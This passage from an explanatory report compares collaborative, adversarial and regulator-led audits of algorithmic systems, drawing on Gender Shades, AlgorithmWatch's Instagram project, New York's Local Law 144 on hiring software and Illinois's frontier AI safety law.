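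Another proposal is for users to organise independently. Both Deng papers on user audits point to Turkopticon, a website where people who do small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk review the clients who hire them. A similar site for auditors could keep its own copies of reports, record how each company responded and warn volunteers about companies that ignored them. Worker Info Exchange already does some of this for Uber drivers, and because it holds the records, the audit can continue even if Uber stops engaging. But an independent group has to find its own funding, and it may not get access to systems that only their owners can open.

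### Giving people a say before launch

All these remedies start after someone has found a problem. Anna Lenhart's *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes involving people earlier. A "decision subject" is someone a system helps make a decision about, such as a tenant applying for a housing voucher.

Lenhart models her proposal on the US Food and Drug Administration's Patient Representative Program, which grew out of demands by patients during the AIDS epidemic. The agency recruits and trains patients, who then advise on matters such as how to design drug trials and what to measure in them. She proposes two pilots for AI. In one, decision subjects would take part when the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, considers a system. In the other, they would help the National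 Institute of Standards and Technology write standards.

A representative on a purchasing team could object while the government can still choose another product or none. Training would also help representatives choose measurements, which participants in the PHAWM workshops found difficult. Lenhart acknowledges that such schemes can end up being just for show if the representatives have no influence over the final decision. One safeguard would be to make the agency publish the representatives' advice and explain in writing why it rejected any of it. A few representatives also can't speak for everyone, as the disagreements among Hawai'i's teachers suggest.

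The purpose of a system deserves as much scrutiny as its results, according to Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. Their "power test" would add four questions to existing audits and assessments:

1. Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
2. Who controls the data, the model and the computers it runs on?
3. Who gets the benefits, and who bears the cost of errors?
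4. Who can contest a decision and have it corrected?

An algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care illustrates the first question. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Choosing patients by a closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

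An audit that checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have passed it. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this risk "bias laundering", in which an organisation makes a political choice about what to predict, turns it into a technical target, and presents the result with the authority of an audit.

Researchers discovered the problem by comparing the health of patients with the same score, so a good technical audit can sometimes raise questions about a system's purpose as well. The power test would require the owner to address that question before anyone had missed out on care. It would achieve little if nobody else had a say in the answers. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before launch, which would give someone other than the owner a reason to challenge a poor answer.

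### Repairing the system doesn't undo past decisions

Repairing a system helps the people it judges afterwards, but not necessarily those it has already judged. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in the way Facebook showed housing advertisements. Meta paid a fine and had to build a new delivery system for them under court supervision. Most people who might have missed an advertisement for a home they wanted would not have known it. *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, points out that these people gained no right to sue and no new information about what they had missed.

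An audit can establish a pattern without giving the people who contest the system anything they can use in court. Metcalf and colleagues describe how German journalists tested software that scored job applicants from video, and found that adding a bookcase to the background changed the scores. To sue, a rejected applicant would first have to learn that software had scored the interview. In an American court, the applicant would then need documents from the company, a legally recognised injury and an expert to explain the model.

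In the invented health example, the program missed 120 of the 300 patients in the poorest areas who later went to hospital. If it had missed patients at the same rate as in other areas, it would have missed 90, so the unequal treatment accounts for about 30 of the 120, although the audit can't show which 30.

The health board could run the repaired program on the old records and list the patients it would now flag. It would have to keep those records and the original scores, which a team that only wants to fix the program might delete. The list wouldn't prove that a phone call would have kept any of those patients out of hospital, but the board could use it to contact them, explain the mistake and offer a review of their care.

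For *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. To contest a decision, they needed help making sense of it, support from other people, and clarity about who was responsible. They would still have these needs after an engineer corrected the model. An audit platform could meet some of them by putting people with similar complaints in touch with each other or with a lawyer.

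In another part of her research, people saw a decision process as fairer when it offered explanations and a way to appeal. This is a good reason to offer both, but it doesn't show that appeals correct wrong decisions. An organisation could make its process seem fairer by adding appeals that rarely change the outcome, so it should also publish how many appeals succeed.

Audits sometimes lead to redress. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used simple rules to help decide whose grants to check. Outside audits showed that the rules discriminated, and *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that the affected students got recourse. Simple written rules make recourse easier, because an agency that still has them and its old records can work out how the rules applied to each student. It can then write to the students, including those who never suspected that an algorithm had flagged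 them.

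## How do collaborative audits compare with adversarial and top-down ones?

In an adversarial audit, outsiders test a system without the owner's commission or consent. In a top-down audit, a regulator, a law or the owner's management determines what the auditor will measure. Affected people can take part in either kind, but they don't have to. Uber's drivers, for example, helped design an audit that Uber had not agreed to. For simplicity, the last two columns of this table describe audits that don't involve affected people.

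| | Collaborative | Adversarial | Top-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the question** | Affected people and data scientists | Outside auditors | A regulator, a law or the owner's managers |
| **Access** | Public use, donated records or whatever the owner grants | Public use, which the owner may block | Internal records, if the rules or the owner provide them |
| **Independence** | Depends on who hosts the audit and pays for it | High, because the owner has no say | Often limited, because the owner hires the auditor |
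| **Coverage** | Harms that participants think of | Systems that outsiders can reach | Every system the rules cover, but only on the measures they name |
| **Cost** | Months of organising, often with unpaid volunteers | Sometimes low, but with a risk of legal bills | Fees for the owner and enforcement costs for the public |
| **Publication** | An owner that hosts the audit may keep it private | The auditors decide | Whatever the rules require |
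| **Power to force change** | Persuasion, publicity and sometimes a new law | Publicity and competition | Legal penalties, if someone enforces them |

### Naming the companies

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ offered software that classified faces as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested this software on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. Any developer could send photographs to these services and get results, so the researchers didn't need the companies' consent.

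The software was right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but it misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Some of the African parliaments' photographs were of lower quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were sharp and consistent. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

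The researchers sent the companies their paper in December 2017, with the names removed. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported the results and named all three. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test with the same photographs in August 2018 and added two companies that the original study hadn't named:

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
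|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions by then. IBM was the quickest, 66 days after receiving the paper, but still had by far the highest error rate of the three. When IBM repeated the test itself, it got an error rate of 3.46%, because it counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

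The results suggest that naming companies in an audit leads them to improve, but the 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos are missing, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so it knew about the problem and still had a high error rate.

The named companies had an unusually easy decision because fixing the errors raised their overall accuracy by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, which gave them a better product to sell. Uber, by contrast, would have to give up revenue to pay its drivers a larger share of each fare.

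The audit measured the software's accuracy, and the companies responded by improving it. To get more varied training data, IBM used Flickr photographs of people who had no chance to consent to being in a face-recognition dataset. Some of them might have preferred a less accurate system, or none. In June 2020, after protests against racism, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to police. Campaigners had cited *Gender Shades* in letters to companies and federal agencies, but the protests make it hard to tell how much the audit contributed to these decisions.

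The 2026 audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan was also adversarial, though its question came from caregivers. It would be harder to repeat than Raji and Buolamwini's audit, for which they could reuse a fixed set of photographs. Repeating the YouTube audit would probably require labeling thousands of new videos, because the recommendations would have changed.

### Threats and blocked access

A company that dislikes an adversarial audit can try to stop it. AlgorithmWatch (2021) reports that it launched a browser add-on in March 2020 to study how Instagram chose what to show people. The add-on copied the posts that appeared in the feeds of about 1,500 volunteers. The results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures showing certain kinds of bodies, and that politicians reached more people if they left text out of their posts. Facebook, which owned Instagram, denied both findings.

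In May 2021 Facebook told the group that the add-on broke its terms of service, which banned automated data collection, and that it would move to "more formal engagement" if they didn't resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. It closed the project on 13 July and deleted its data because it couldn't risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them", and said the company had repeatedly looked for ways to continue the project without violating users' privacy.

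Facebook's privacy argument had some basis, because the volunteers had agreed to share their feeds but the friends and strangers whose posts appeared there had not. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted those people's data on arrival, and that anyone could check this in its public code. AlgorithmWatch, the smaller party, gave up before a court or regulator could decide whether this was good enough.

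Facebook never had to go to court, so this kind of pressure costs a company little. It may also distort what is known about adversarial audits, because projects that end after a warning letter often leave no published record. AlgorithmWatch spoke out only after Facebook had disabled the accounts of the New York University researchers who were studying its advertising.

Facebook said it had offered the university's researchers its own data. But an auditor who accepts such an offer has to trust company records that can be incomplete. A few days before Britain's December 2019 general election, almost half of the British advertisements in Facebook's public archive disappeared. AlgorithmWatch proposed that an independent institution manage researchers' access to company data, which would at least prevent either side from setting the terms alone.

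The volunteers made the Instagram project partly collaborative, but their involvement gave it no legal protection. The group also had to protect the volunteers, and had designed the add-on so that Facebook couldn't identify them. The Uber drivers were in a stronger position because they had a legal right to their records.

### New York's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require audits of commercial algorithms for bias. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain kinds of software to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

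In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants as a job seeker would. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said it didn't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider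 who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

The law did have some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for New York jobs. This may help or hurt applicants, since nobody has to audit the human recruiters who do the work instead.

### When the law fixes the measure

Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, the share of one group that the software selects divided by the share of the group it selects most often. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The New York law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software.

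The published reports contained 386 of these ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Hiring software may be mostly fair, or employers with bad results may have withheld them, because a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the law at $547,500 a year and point out that losing a lawsuit can cost much more.

Local Law 144 covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. An audit under it would not have checked for the problem in the first algorithmic hiring case that the federal employment regulator settled, in 2023, which involved software that automatically rejected older applicants.

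Even for the groups it covers, the impact ratio ignores whether the software chose the right people. In this invented example, everyone the software selected was qualified:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 250 |
| Applicants selected | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 200 (50%) | 50 (20%) |

The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, yet a qualified woman is two and a half times as likely to be rejected as a qualified man. Software that picked names at random would also score close to 1.0 in a large enough group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé-screening tools, calls a version of this the "illusion of neutrality", in which a tool looks unbiased because it screens candidates poorly.

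The impact ratio does have one advantage over a measure based on qualifications. It needs only the number of applicants and the number selected, so it is less easily distorted by biased judgments of who is qualified. If those judgments come from past managers' ratings, they include the managers' prejudices. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites research on age discrimination in which software that had seemed fair showed a ten-point gap between groups after researchers corrected biased labels in the test data.

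A fixed measure is also easy to repeat. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their firm, Eticas.ai, built to automate much of the work. Choosing what to study takes up several of the nine steps in the guide to community-led audits, which Galdon Clavell also co-wrote, whereas under Local Law 144 New York City has already made most of those choices.

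Employers and auditors still have some room to influence the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they can leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as they disclose the omission. The city's rules also don't specify how the auditor should get access to the software or interpret the evidence. Most employers rent their software from another company, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the model or its training data. An auditor hired under the law may therefore know little more about the software than Buolamwini and Gebru knew about the systems they tested.

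Applicants have no part in this process. The law's designers expected them to read the audits and avoid unfair employers, but the students visited an average of 17 to 19 pages per search and often found no audit. None of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant invited at the start might have asked for something else, such as a way to challenge a rejection.

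### Who checks the checkers?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

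Both offices applied the same law to the same companies, so neither the audit's design nor the choice of systems can explain the difference. The department hadn't used its own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology experts. The 17 are only potential violations, and the department might have rejected some after a full investigation.

The department relied mainly on complaints but had received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

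The department told the Comptroller it had no evidence of widespread violations, but a complaint system that loses most of its calls would not produce much evidence either way. The city agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to research why complaints were so rare or to start looking for unreported violations. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to look for violations without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and seldom used it.

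Enforcement may get stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general. WilmerHale and DLA Piper are law firms that advise businesses, and Timko and Schmidt's consultancy sells help with these audits, so all three have a commercial reason to emphasise the risk.

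### Illinois from 2028

Illinois will require a different kind of top-down audit for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

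According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor will check whether the company has met its obligations under the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate. Under the Act, the company must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. Because the company writes the framework, part of the audit will compare its conduct with its own promises. A cautious company that promises a lot could therefore do worse in the audit than one that promises little.

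This is mostly an audit of an organisation, whereas New York's is an audit of what software does. The Act is chiefly about catastrophic risks, so a company could pass while its image generator still produced stereotyped pictures like those WeAudit's students reported. That would be consistent with the Act's purpose, but a user who saw that a model had "passed an independent audit" could easily misunderstand what the auditor had checked.

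The Illinois Act avoids two weaknesses of the New York law by placing the audit duty on the company that develops the model and by using a revenue threshold, which leaves less room to argue about who is covered. According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. But the developer still pays the auditor. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to need an audit.

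Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the Act creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns. Employees can know about problems that no outsider could detect, but they are less likely to know how a model treats someone whose language or disability nobody at the company shares.

### Cooperation without the applicants

A system's owner can also invite experts to audit it and leave out the people it affects. Pymetrics, a hiring company, had job applicants play computer games. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes how its model learned from the game results of a client's best employees in a role, then scored applicants by how well they matched. The company had already written software, audit-AI, to check the model's results against federal hiring guidelines.

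University researchers published an outside audit of the company pymetrics in 2021. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) explains that they wanted to know whether pymetrics was keeping its commitment to fairness. Company employees introduced the researchers to the system, supplied the information they requested and helped them with the code. The researchers then concluded, without the company's involvement, that pymetrics had passed, "subject to the qualifications and limitations we state".

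The researchers could study both how the system worked and what answers it gave. Outsiders who could only play the games would have struggled to learn nearly as much. Cooperation also made it easier to test the company's safeguards, which might not be visible in the results.

But checking whether pymetrics kept its promises can't settle whether they were the right promises to make. The model looked for people who resembled a company's current top employees, and an applicant could reasonably doubt that this is a good way to define talent. An applicant with a tremor might have asked whether a timed game measured anything relevant to the job.

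Critics use the term audit-washing for audits that make a system look more trustworthy than the evidence justifies. A system's owner can do this by choosing an easy question, hiring a friendly auditor or quoting the word "passed" without the qualifications. Cooperative auditors can answer that they see things no one else can, and that publishing the audit's limitations lets readers judge the result. This is a fair defence of the researchers but a weaker one of a company that advertises the verdict, because few of its customers will read the limitations.

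It helps when someone other than the audited organization pays the auditors. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, was part of a research project funded by the European Union. The auditors didn't need the agency's fees, but they still needed its help, and the agency cooperated throughout.

Pymetrics passed its audit and kept operating, so the audit can't show whether a bad result would have stopped the system. A system's owner could make its commitment clearer by announcing in advance what it would change after a failure and letting the auditors publish whatever they found.

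### Is one design better at finding harm?

A fair comparison would use at least two of the designs on the same system, at about the same time and with similar budgets. The audits of Twitter's image cropping come fairly close, because several kinds of auditor examined it. The company's own two tests reached different results, but experts ran both and the second used a far bigger sample, so they can't show whether involving affected people helps.

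The bounty that followed is better evidence for inviting outsiders, since entrants found harms that Twitter hadn't tested for. But they also had the company's published study and code. A second team of experts with the same material might have found some of these problems too.

IndieLabel's auditors reproduced some of the experts' findings and added to them, though again the experts had gone first. The YouTube audit offers another partial comparison. Its researchers had caregivers' guidance in Kyrgyzstan but not in Algeria, where they couldn't interpret the results. The caregivers' guidance is a plausible explanation for the difference, but this doesn't prove it, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

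A proper experiment could give three teams the same system and the same budget. One team would include affected people and let them help choose the questions, another would consist of outside experts, and the third would apply a measure fixed by law. The organisers could hide some known faults and count how many each team found, much as the PHAWM researchers tampered with a search ranking. This would favour faults the organisers could think of, so independent judges would also need to assess any unexpected findings.

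Without such an experiment, differences between published audits may reflect which systems people chose to audit. Suppose that 30 out of 100 systems have a serious fault, and that every kind of audit detects every fault. Owners invite auditors to examine 40% of the sound systems but only 10% of the faulty ones. Adversarial auditors follow up complaints, so they examine 60% of the faulty systems and 10% of the sound ones.

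| How the systems were chosen | Systems audited | With a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's invitation | 31 | 3 (10%) |
| Outsiders following complaints | 25 | 18 (72%) |
| Law that covers everyone | 100 | 30 (30%) |

A reader who saw only the last column would think that adversarial auditors were seven times as good at finding faults as invited ones, although all three methods are assumed to be equally good. The real numbers are unknown, but the bias probably does make adversarial audits look better than invited ones. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon to their study after learning that police were using its software. Pymetrics, by contrast, already had its own tool for testing fairness when outside auditors arrived.

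The same caution applies to what happens after an audit. Microsoft could use better data to reduce its errors and please its customers. If the errors had made its software profitable, naming the company might have achieved much less.

### Using one kind of audit to start another

These kinds of audit can also be used in sequence. Suppose several people with a stammer report that video-interview software keeps cutting them off. They could compare experiences on a collaborative platform and help data scientists design a test, perhaps using recordings of the same answers with and without pauses. If the test found a difference, a regulator could demand the software company's records to find out how many applicants the problem had affected. The applicants could then help decide what would count as a remedy.

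Each group would contribute something the others lack. The applicants know what went wrong, the data scientists can tell whether it is part of a pattern, and the regulator can see files that the company would never show a volunteer.

Something like this has already happened in New York. The city reviewed the audits of 32 companies, which it identified from publications by Cornell University, where Wright's team had organised the student searches, and the American Civil Liberties Union. These outside researchers supplied leads that the complaint line had not. The Comptroller's staff then used the same list to test the city's work and showed how little the city had done with it.

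The students were standing in for applicants, however, and real applicants would find it harder to start this process. Many may not know that employers used software to assess them, since the study found notices at only 13 of 391 employers. They also have to reach an official who will act, and the city declined to fully investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller identified. A regulator that wanted user reports to lead to inspections could start by requiring every employer to tell applicants which software it used, with a link for reporting problems. It could also publish how many of those reports it had investigated.
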